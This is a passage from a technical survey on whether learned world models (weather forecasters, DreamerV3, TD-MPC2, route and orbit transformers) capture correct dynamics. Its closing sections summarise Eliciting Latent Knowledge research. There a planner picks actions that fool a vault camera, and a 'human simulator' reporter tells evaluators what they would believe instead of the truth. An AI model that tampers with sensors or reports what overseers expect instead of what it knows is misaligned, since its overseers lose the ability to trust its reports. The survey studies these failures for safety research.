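The model also passed a test with hurricanes. Weak low-pressure areas over the tropical Atlantic didn't develop, while those that started with pressure more than about 5 hPa below normal intensified rapidly. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the moisture from the air, a storm that had grown before died out. This is what should happen, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour. The result couldn't have come from an example in the training data, which contained no dry hurricanes.

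These results make it unlikely that the model only replays weather patterns from its training data. But Hakim and Masanam judged the responses by whether they resembled known theory, and they didn't run the same experiments in a physics-based model. A response can have the right direction and roughly the right timing but the wrong strength.

### An atmosphere that is too calm

Ordinary forecasts did get storm strength wrong. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ERA5 and with the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model. Pangu-Weather's grid points are about 28 km apart at the equator, but its forecasts contained too little variation on scales below 500 to 700 km. For Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa more than five days ahead. The IFS predicted 957 hPa, and the actual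 pressure was 944 hPa, so the storm was much stronger than Pangu-Weather predicted.

Bonavita also split the wind into two parts. The geostrophic wind is the part that exactly balances the pressure differences against the effect of the Earth's rotation:

$$\mathbf{V}_g = \frac{1}{f}\, \hat{\mathbf{k}} \times \nabla_p \Phi$$

Here $\Phi$ is the geopotential, which is proportional to the height of a pressure surface, $f$ is the Coriolis parameter, and $\hat{\mathbf{k}}$ points upwards. The rest of the wind is weaker, but it makes air converge and rise, which produces clouds and rain. Both parts of the wind were too weak in Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The second was too weak even relative to the first, increasingly so as the forecast went on. The rising and sinking motions calculated from the winds were about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts at the same resolution.

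Away from the equator, Pangu-Weather's winds are closer to geostrophic balance than real winds are, so a test that only penalises departures from balance would rate the model above the actual atmosphere. A test based on an approximate law should instead compare the model's departures with those found in nature, and reject departures that are too small as well as those that are too large.

Bonavita applied the same calculations to the IFS, and its forecasts stayed close to ERA5. The method of measurement therefore probably did not cause the difference. However, the wind averages cover only a few days in September 2023 and only one machine-learned model.

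Standard error scores didn't show any of this. From three to ten days ahead, Pangu-Weather's errors were slightly smaller than those of the IFS. Smooth forecasts have an advantage on these scores for the same reason that a squared-error decoder draws two half-bright balls. A strong storm forecast in the wrong place counts as two errors. But averaging isn't the whole explanation, because Bonavita found that after only 12 hours Pangu-Weather's forecasts were already much smoother than the average of many IFS forecasts.

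Later work has tried to make machine-learned forecasts more consistent. *FastNet* (2025) does this by changing the loss function, and argues for looking beyond the usual error scores. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) provides a framework for evaluating physical consistency. If a law is part of the training loss, a model's obeying it is weaker evidence that the model has learned the underlying dynamics, so it makes sense to reserve some laws for testing.

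### Checking the effect of an internal change

The checks so far apply to a model's output. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used them to find out what an internal quantity in GraphCast does. GraphCast stores 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe. MacMillan and Ouellette used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the numbers at each point as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Each point is described by at most 32 of 4,096 features.

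One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. To test whether GraphCast uses it, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength by up to 50% in either direction at every six-hour step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The predicted storm became stronger as they increased the feature's strength. The largest increase produced a runaway storm that could not exist, but in the other cases the storm followed roughly the usual path and weakened over land.

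They then checked whether the altered storms were still physically possible. In a hurricane, the pressure must drop towards the centre steeply enough to keep the air on its circular path:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

$Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ is the distance from the eye and $v$ is the speed of the circling wind. At Ida's latitude, a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the eye requires the pressure surface to slope by about 5.5 metres per kilometre. A wind of 60 m/s at the same distance requires about 7.8 metres per kilometre, which is 42% steeper. An edit that raised the wind speed without changing the slope would therefore fail the check.

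Wind and pressure stayed in balance for moderate changes. MacMillan and Ouellette also tested the conservation of mass and the hydrostatic balance between pressure and the weight of the air above, and both held approximately. They couldn't expect exact hydrostatic balance, because ERA5 itself departs from it by amounts equivalent to about 0.1 °C.

The result is good evidence that the feature affects the predicted strength of hurricanes, but weaker evidence that it represents a hurricane with its wind and pressure in balance. The edit was in the eighth of 16 layers, and MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that later layers may have repaired an unbalanced state. Making equally large changes to unrelated features would help test this, since balanced output after those changes too would suggest that the later layers repair unbalanced states in general.

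Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, found that no single feature contains everything about a cyclone. They compared GraphCast's features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones. They measured how widely each property is spread with an effective number of features, which is 2 if two features share the property equally. It was about 19 for position, 60 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. When they retrained the autoencoder with other random seeds, the features changed, but the properties were still spread over several features.

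Changing one feature, as MacMillan and Ouellette did, may therefore leave much of the information about a storm's intensity unchanged. But Liu and colleagues measured only correlations, so some of those 703 features may have no influence on the forecast.

They also found that in the early layers, the feature that best tracked a cyclone's position matched the storm's current state more closely than its state six hours later, which GraphCast has to predict. In the deeper layers, this was reversed. Liu and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Beylich and colleagues that decodes GraphCast's intermediate layers into weather maps. Applying the wind and pressure check to such maps could show whether an edited storm is already balanced at the eighth layer or becomes balanced later, provided that the added decoder doesn't restore the balance itself.

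## Can a model perform well while its learned dynamics are wrong?

Pangu-Weather's forecasts had slightly smaller errors than a physics-based model's, but its predicted storms were too weak. A controller's reward is an even less direct test of a world model, because it depends only on the controller's actions. MuZero, for example, plays well despite errors in its predictions. To measure how wrong a model's dynamics can be while it still performs well, we need a definition of "correct" that doesn't depend on the task or on the latent coordinates.

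### Faithful latent world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose one. Write $r(s) = h(g(s))$ for the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$. A latent world model is faithful if

$$f(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a)) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a, \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(s) \neq r(s') \quad \text{whenever } s \neq s'$$

The first condition, on the dynamics, requires that encoding the current environment state and predicting one step ahead gives the same latent state as letting the environment take that step and encoding the result. The second condition requires different environment states to have different latent states, so that no information is lost.

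A model can be faithful without being readable. If the matrix $A$ from the spring example were the true dynamics, the scrambled version with 0.7 and 1.3 on its diagonal would be perfectly faithful. The model that stores only $q^2 + v^2$ meets the first condition, since multiplying by 1.01 always gives the right next value. It fails the second because a stretched spring at rest and a relaxed spring in motion can have the same latent state.

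In this definition, the latent state is a function of only the current environment state. This is a simplification for models with memory, whose latent states also depend on what came before.

### Scoring a rollout without decoding it

To test the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They encode the start of each recorded episode, let the latent dynamics predict $H$ steps from the recorded actions, and compare the result with the latent state encoded from what really happened. They compute an R² for each latent coordinate and average these, giving more weight to coordinates that vary more. The weights cancel the denominators of the R² values, which leaves

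$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2}$$

where $e$ runs over episodes and $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded latent state at step $H$. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon.

A model can have a high LRC without having learned the task's dynamics, because a latent state that has lost most of its information may be easy to predict. In the Reacher task, a two-link arm has to bring its tip to a target that stays still during an episode. If the latent state contained only the target's position, LRC would be 100% at every horizon, even though the model would have learned nothing about the arm. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also fit probes to the encoded latent states to find out what they contain.

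Probes alone are not enough to detect wrong dynamics either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider illustrate this with a simulation that involves no learned model. A planner controlled the cart-pole using the true state and the true simulator, and they added increasing amounts of random noise to the simulator's predictions. Both LRC and reward fell, but the probes' R² stayed at 1. The set-up guaranteed that R² would not change, because the probes read encoded states and the noise affected only predicted ones.

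Another version kept the predictions exact and added the noise to the encoder. LRC collapsed, while the probes still did well and the reward could stay high. A low LRC therefore doesn't prove that the latent dynamics are wrong, because the rollout may have started from a slightly wrong state, and correct dynamics can enlarge a small error.

LRC also depends on the relative scale of the latent coordinates. Suppose a model has two coordinates, position and velocity, and it predicts position perfectly but always predicts the average velocity. If both coordinates have the same variance, LRC is 50%. If the velocity coordinate were ten times larger, the same predictions would score 1%, and if it were ten times smaller, they would score 99%. Rotating the latent space or scaling all of it equally doesn't change LRC, but comparing LRC between models with different latent spaces requires some caution.

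### Three models on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three tasks: pendulum swing-up, cart-pole swing-up and Reacher. They trained each model separately on camera images and on the true state, with four random seeds for each combination. LeWorldModel accepts only images, so they wrote a version that accepts states. The test set for each task had 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, in which a random controller with occasional bursts of strong pushes visited a wide range of states.

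On the cart-pole, all three models did well when they received the true state. DreamerV3 earned a reward of 871, TD-MPC2 878 and LeWorldModel 757. The table shows LRC after ten steps and the probes' velocity error, as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets.

| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | true state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
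| DreamerV3 | images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | images and true velocities | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | true state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | images and true velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWorldModel | true state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWorldModel | images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| LeWorldModel | images and true velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |

When trained on images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards, although their rollouts were poor after only a few steps. Over longer horizons, their rollouts became little better than a prediction that nothing moves.

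One reason is that neither controller relies on long rollouts when it acts. DreamerV3 uses rollouts to learn its behaviour, but picks each action from a latent state encoded from real frames. TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead, relies on its value network beyond that, and plans again at the next frame. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that training on a single task may allow shortcuts that work only for that task, or that the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that makes up for errors in the latent dynamics.

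The choice of test episodes probably matters too. The test episodes came from a random controller, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from experience that their own controllers collected as they became more skilled. LeWorldModel trained on 1,000 episodes from the same kind of random controller and 1,000 from a trained TD-MPC2 controller, so the test episodes were more like its training data. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may predict better along the paths that their controllers usually take, as He and colleagues found for MuZero. But the choice of episodes can't be the whole explanation, because TD-MPC2 reached 97.4% on the same episodes when it received the true state.

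LeWorldModel had the opposite combination, a high LRC and a low reward. With images as input, its ten-step LRC was 96.7% and its reward was 151. Adding true velocities raised the LRC to 99.6% but the reward to only 178.

As with probes, the error can be large even when R² is high. After 30 steps, LeWorldModel had an LRC of 99.9% from true states and 94.4% from single images with true velocities. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 3% and 24% of the latent states' normal spread. The first model solved the task, and the second earned a reward of 195.

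LeWorldModel's reward also depends on a planner that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added after training. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that the usual way of planning with such models can produce poor results even with a good model. The planner rates a plan only by its last predicted state, but the controller carries out only the first part of the plan before making a new one. Rating the states along the way recovered much of the lost performance. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's planner already did this, using a small network to decode each predicted latent state into physical quantities and adding up the distances from the goal. So this flaw can't explain the low rewards from images, although errors in the small network might contribute.

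*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common assumption that a model with lower prediction error gives better control.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider claim in their abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. An apparent exception in their own results is the version of LeWorldModel that received true cart-pole states, which solved the task with almost perfect 30-step rollouts and a velocity error below 1%. The claim fits the models trained on images much better. Elsewhere, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider more cautiously describe their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, not as evidence that all latent world models fail in this way.

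### Velocities and bent coordinates

Two experiments on the cart-pole were run to find the cause of the poor rollouts. Across all three tasks, the probes' position errors were mostly between 0 and 7% and differed little between images and true states. Their velocity errors were between 3 and 22% and were clearly higher from images. Prediction errors were also largest where the cart or pole moved fast.

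An error in the initial velocity can ruin a rollout even if the dynamics are perfect. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give the length of a 30-step cart-pole rollout as both 0.6 and 0.3 seconds. The longer figure is probably right, because the reward is at most 1 per simulator step of 0.01 seconds, so a 500-step episode could total 871 only if each control step covered two simulator steps. For a uniform pole one metre long, balanced upright on a fixed hinge, a small error in the angle grows about fivefold in 0.6 seconds. In the same time, a velocity error of 10 degrees per second produces an angle error of about 13 degrees.

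In the first experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore trained new models that received the true velocities along with the images. During the rollout, the models got no velocities and had to predict them. TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, so much of its failure came from a bad starting state and not from the rule that predicts the next state. Its reward hardly changed, which is further evidence that its controller doesn't need accurate ten-step rollouts. DreamerV3 got worse, perhaps because the velocities reach the part of the model that processes new frames but not the part that predicts without them.

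The second experiment was the scrambling test mentioned earlier, in which LeWorldModel's controller failed once the five true numbers had passed through two or more invertible layers. Each layer is a matrix, and a nonlinear function is applied only between layers, so a single layer is a linear change of coordinates, like $M$ in the spring example. The controller still worked with one layer but failed with two, even though the nonlinear function between them is mild, shrinking negative values to a fifth of their size and leaving positive ones unchanged.

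The probes still recovered positions quite well in the failed condition, with errors of about 0.5% for one layer and just over 1.5% for two. If the probe trained on shuffled targets misses the angle by about 90 degrees on average, as random guessing would, 1.5% of that is little more than one degree. An error that small seems unlikely to prevent the swing-up on its own. LRC fell along with the reward, so predicting in the bent coordinates is probably harder than finding the state in them.

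### A street map that cannot exist

Researchers have found similar gaps in transformers trained to continue sequences, which have no separate encoder or latent dynamics. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained three transformers on routes through Manhattan: one on shortest routes, one on slightly varied shortest routes, and one on random walks. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" or "south-west". The true street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

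Nearly every turn the transformers predicted was legal, but legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate why with a version of Connect Four played on a grid 1,000 rows high until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, every continuation possible after one must be possible after the other. They call this compression. If the intersections or destinations differ, some continuations must be possible after only one of the routes, and the distinction score measures how many of these the transformer gets right. The two tests resemble the two conditions for a faithful model, that the same state should lead to the same future and that different states should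 remain distinct.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 on both new tests. The probe scores are high in every row, so a probe alone would not have revealed the problem here either.

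Vafa and colleagues then drew a map from routes that the random-walk transformer generated. They kept the real intersections and added a new street only when a route couldn't be explained otherwise. The map contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they randomly corrupted correct routes at the transformer's error rate. The map from those routes looked much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the transformer's map.

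The errors made the shortest-route transformer unreliable when it had to handle detours. When random legal detours replaced 1% of its turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk transformer handled detours much better, and 74% of its routes were still valid when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk transformer's activations and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of the intersections, they found a direction in the activations that identified the intersection with at least 90% accuracy. When they shifted the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the transformer predicted the turn that would reach the destination from there. To test whether the transformer had learned the streets, they inserted an intersection's direction, supplied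 a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the impossible streets to errors in tracking the position on this map. The directions for thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, so activating one partly activates others. Test routes were also much longer than training routes, with a median of 32 moves between start and destination compared with 9. Late in a long route, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become dominant. Removing the activity of wrong intersections reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. This intervention helps diagnose the errors, but the transformer could not use it by itself to fix them because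 it requires knowing the true position.

Both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs checked from the compression test, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

The two studies agree that the transformer's long routes are unreliable, and Beckmann and colleagues have the better evidence about why. A map drawn from a model's outputs doesn't separate what the model stores from how well the model uses it. The stored map is still imperfect, because one in four streets fails the strictest test. A planner that relied on the generated routes would go wrong whether the fault lay in the map or in the tracking.

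### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined the same question in physics. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on sequences of planetary positions from ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next position in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

Johannes Kepler could also predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained those ellipses and also applies to falling apples and tides. To find out whether the transformer's knowledge was more like Kepler's or Newton's, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. If its predictions of orbits were based on Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn the task.

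The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues then trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. Each of the other four samples gave a different formula. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

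That comparison model had an advantage. A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so positions contain little information about that mass, even though the force is proportional to it. But a transformer that used Newton's law without knowing the planet's mass should still have produced a force that falls with the square of the distance.

The input format was a handicap as well. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU), so a bin is 0.014 AU wide. In a week, the sun's gravity bends the path of a planet at the Earth's distance by

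$$\frac{GM}{r^2}\,(\Delta t)^2 \approx 39.5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{52}\right)^2 \approx 0.015 \text{ AU}$$

which is about one bin. Rounding can therefore hide most of the effect of gravity between neighbouring positions, and for planets farther out the effect is smaller still. Fitting a curve through many positions works much better with such data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the format of the positions mattered. In the trained transformer, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its bin's code with an R² of only 0.86, which is too crude for calculating distances. They trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet per sequence and a sun of fixed mass. They supplied positions as continuous numbers instead of bins, added noise to the earlier positions during training so that errors would not build up in rollouts, and varied how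 many earlier positions the transformer could use.

When the transformer's context held 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it held only two, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Two neighbouring positions are enough to apply Newton's law, because together they determine the position and velocity. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context makes the transformer calculate forces, while a long one makes it fit curves.

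Part of the first result follows from arithmetic. For short time steps, the force per unit of mass is approximately

$$\frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

in each direction. If a layer contains the two input positions and the prediction, a linear probe can combine them into the force's components, even if the network never calculated the force as a separate quantity. The probe couldn't obtain the strength of the force in this way, however, and the strength was equally readable. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the test of training on a few forces, so their transformer might still fail it.

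The transformer with the long memory also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This transformer may also count as faithful. For one planet and a sun of known mass, the shape and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa. Kepler's description is then an invertible rewriting of the environment state, and its dynamics are especially simple because only the place on the ellipse changes. It would fail if a second large planet or a rocket engine disturbed the orbit. A faithful model must predict correctly for every state and action, so whether this transformer is faithful depends on which states and actions we include.

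### Must a capable agent contain a correct model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that seems to point the other way. It covers environments with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent and each reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a chain of up to $n$ sub-goals or a choice between such chains. It must achieve every goal at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues show that one can then calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

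$$\lvert \hat P - P \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a switch turns on a lamp with an unknown probability. We ask the agent to commit, with its first action, to one of two goals for ten presses: the lamp lights at most $k$ times, or it lights more than $k$ times. If the agent chooses "more than six" when $k = 6$ and "at most seven" when $k = 7$, the probability must be about 0.7. An agent that reliably picks the better bet for every $k$ must have this information in its policy, however it was trained.

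The guarantee depends on the length of the goals. For $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.75 for chains of two sub-goals, which is almost uninformative, but at most 0.25 for ten and 0.07 for a hundred. Even a capable agent can miss rare events. For $P = 0.01$ and a hundred sub-goals, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that performs perfectly on one-step goals need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

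An agent trained for one task doesn't meet the premise. The cart-pole controllers in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's study had a single goal, to swing the pole up and keep it there, and their training never required them to choose between bets on how the cart would respond to a push. Many different dynamics have the same best actions. If the best action is a full push to the left, it usually remains the best action when the motor is 5% stronger, so the controller can succeed without accurate information about the motor's strength.

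The premise may be less demanding than it looks, because the proof uses only a small set of goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities fairly accurately from agents that did well on average but failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the environment, and weakens the required generality. All of these results still require agents that are competent at more than one task.

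Even for a fully general agent, the theorem would not show that its latent dynamics $f$ are correct. The theorem concerns information that can be extracted from the agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't establish how the agent uses that information. An agent could have a poor $f$ and a policy network that makes up for it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider raise this as one possibility for TD-MPC2.

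The theorem suggests a test that needs no decoder. If an agent's choices don't determine the transition probabilities accurately, there must be goals at which it does worse than the theorem requires. A tester could freeze the world model and give the agent a new goal, such as holding the cart at the left end of the rail while the pole hangs still. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 would need new reward, value and policy networks, and only the frozen latent dynamics should supply the predictions. Otherwise the new networks could learn to avoid the errors that the test is meant to find.

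## What if the fact that matters does not appear in the observation?

If a latent world model is faithful and its image decoder makes no errors, the decoded rollout shows exactly what the camera will record. It can still mislead a viewer, because the camera may miss the fact the viewer cares about.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. A vault protecting a diamond has a camera and too many mechanical and electronic devices for anyone to operate by hand. A predictor takes the camera's frames so far and a proposed sequence of commands for the devices, and outputs the frames that would follow. A planner uses the predictor to compare many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted frames look best to humans. PlaNet's planner works in much the same way, but it chooses by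 reward instead of human approval of the frames.

Some action sequences would look good only because they interfere with the camera. For example, they might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen showing it in front of the lens. The predicted frames would show a diamond on its pedestal, and they would be correct, since the camera would record that. They would also pass a check against mechanics, because a diamond at rest is physically possible.

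Extra cameras would make such plans harder to find, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A powerful enough planner might find a plan that fools every camera, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own control system.

The predictor's latent state may nevertheless contain the theft. If the screen is going to rip an hour later and reveal an empty pedestal, the predictor has to keep track of the screen and the missing diamond to get the later frame right. Latent knowledge is information of this kind, which the model represents but its output doesn't show. (Christiano and colleagues give no formal definition of knowledge and rely on clear cases.)

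This argument depends on the theft having visible consequences later. If the training recordings are too short to include any, a vault with a diamond and a vault without one can share the same latent state, and no decoder could then tell them apart. Different spring states shared a latent state in the same way in the model that stored only $q^2 + v^2$.

### Two reporters, one set of labels

To extract latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a network that takes the latent state and a question in words, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and outputs an answer. It resembles a probe that can answer questions about many quantities. People create the training labels by looking at the frames and commands and answering the questions themselves. Clever tampering would fool them, so they label only simple situations, such as those in which a weaker program runs the vault and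 any tampering is obvious.

Two quite different reporters fit these labels. The direct translator converts what the latent state represents into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted frames. For a single question, they can be written as

$$R_{\text{direct}}(z) = \nu(z), \qquad R_{\text{human}}(z) = H(d(z), a)$$

where $\nu$ translates latent states into facts, as in Peper and colleagues' condition, $d$ is the decoder, $a$ stands for the commands, and $H$ is the judgement a person would form. The table compares their answers to the question of whether the diamond is in the room.

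| Situation | Decoded frames | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens | Tape, then a diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief hides a perfect screen in front of the lens | Diamond | No | Yes | None that anyone can trust |

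Both reporters score perfectly on the first three rows, so training may produce either. Adding the fourth row with the label a person would give, "yes", would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly. Even if people were fooled in only 10 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator would disagree with 10 labels and the human simulator with none, because $H$ produced the labels.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It calls an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own world model. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will copy the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce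 a system that copies the evaluator.

The second theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest system, but training could still happen to produce one. The theorem also assumes that the training method does not favour any system over others that do equally well on the training cases. It might therefore not apply to a method that uses the network's internals to favour one kind of reporter.

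If the predictor's dynamics are bad, the direct translator will accurately report a wrong prediction, so the checks against known laws are still necessary.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for such a method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a conceivable situation in which that training would produce the wrong reporter. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, because they want a method that works however the predictor represents the world. A rejected proposal may still work on many real models.

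Better labels are an obvious first step. A trusted person could run the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator uses the ninth. A typical viewer may not think of that one, so a reporter that imitates such a viewer could get the label wrong. But a reporter that imitates an ideally careful viewer, who checks all 100, would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

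The remaining proposals accept that both reporters fit the labels and try to make training prefer the direct translator.

A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, which only has to find the diamond in the latent state, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people interpret what they see. This can fail when the predictor is very large, because translation can get more complicated as the predictor becomes more detailed, while the human simulator stays the same size. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, for example, the translator needs a rule for recognising a diamond among atoms.

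A narrow question makes the shortcut even simpler. To imitate people's answers about the diamond, a reporter may need to know little more than whether a diamond is visible in the frame. The latent state probably represents this because the decoder has to draw the diamond, so restricting the reporter to a linear probe would not rule out the shortcut.

Penalising computation could favour the direct translator, because the predictor has already worked out what happens to the diamond and the translator can look up the answer. The human simulator has to infer a belief from the frames. But if the training cases are easy for people to understand, this inference takes a modest, fixed amount of computation, and looking up a fact spread over trillions of variables could take more. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the one against penalising complexity, because a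 training set with hard enough reasoning problems might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

**Checking consistency.** Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator would output "tampering" for the first and "no tampering" for the second, which should make a person suspicious. But training against such inconsistencies would reward any reporter whose answers pass the checks people can apply, and a false story can be consistent. Producing a consistent false story might take more computation than translating honestly, and Christiano and colleagues describe their argument against relying on consistency checks as far from watertight.

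Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the latent state. This should count against a human simulator, which ignores any difference that doesn't show in the frames. But a bad reporter could use the hidden differences as random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the latent state without being informative about the diamond.

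### When the model's concepts are different

All these remedies assume that the latent state contains something for the direct translator to translate. A person may think of the diamond as being "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor stores what material is at each point in space. Translation is then easy, because the reporter can look for the diamond's coordinates and check which description they match.

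Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology mismatch" for cases where a predictor's concepts don't correspond to people's. The predictor might use finer concepts than people do, such as atoms, or coarser ones, such as patterns in whole societies that leave out individuals. The researchers worry most about messy representations that fit neither description and have no short explanation in human terms.

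This problem is harder than that of the unknown coordinates in the spring model, where measured positions and velocities were enough to find $M^{-1}$ and the same matrix was valid everywhere. In the vault, labels from visible events don't determine the translation for invisible ones. Othello-GPT gave a mild example of mismatched concepts, because it encodes discs by whose turn it is instead of by colour. Researchers could discover the mismatch because they knew the true board at every move.

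A weather forecaster may want to know something vaguer, such as where a front is, but a learned model might predict temperature and wind well without any internal quantity that matches the lines forecasters draw. Friedl and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the system and the people who train it use the same variables. They ask what would count as an honest answer if nothing in the system's model corresponds to the question.

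### Early experiments in language models

The first experiments tested parts of this problem in language models, which predict text, not in world models of physical environments. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without any labels. It takes a question with "yes" attached and the same question with "no" attached, and a probe gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises

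$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the useless solution of giving both versions a probability of one half.

The probe is trained without human labels, so it can't learn human errors from them. But the formula doesn't separate the two reporters either. For the hidden theft, the direct translator would give $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$, and the human simulator would give $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$. Both have a loss of zero, which makes this the simplest form of the counterexample to consistency checks.

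In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering. Each example is a text with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements can all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because something interfered with them. The task is to tell these cases apart using a model that predicts the measurements. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left much room for improvement.

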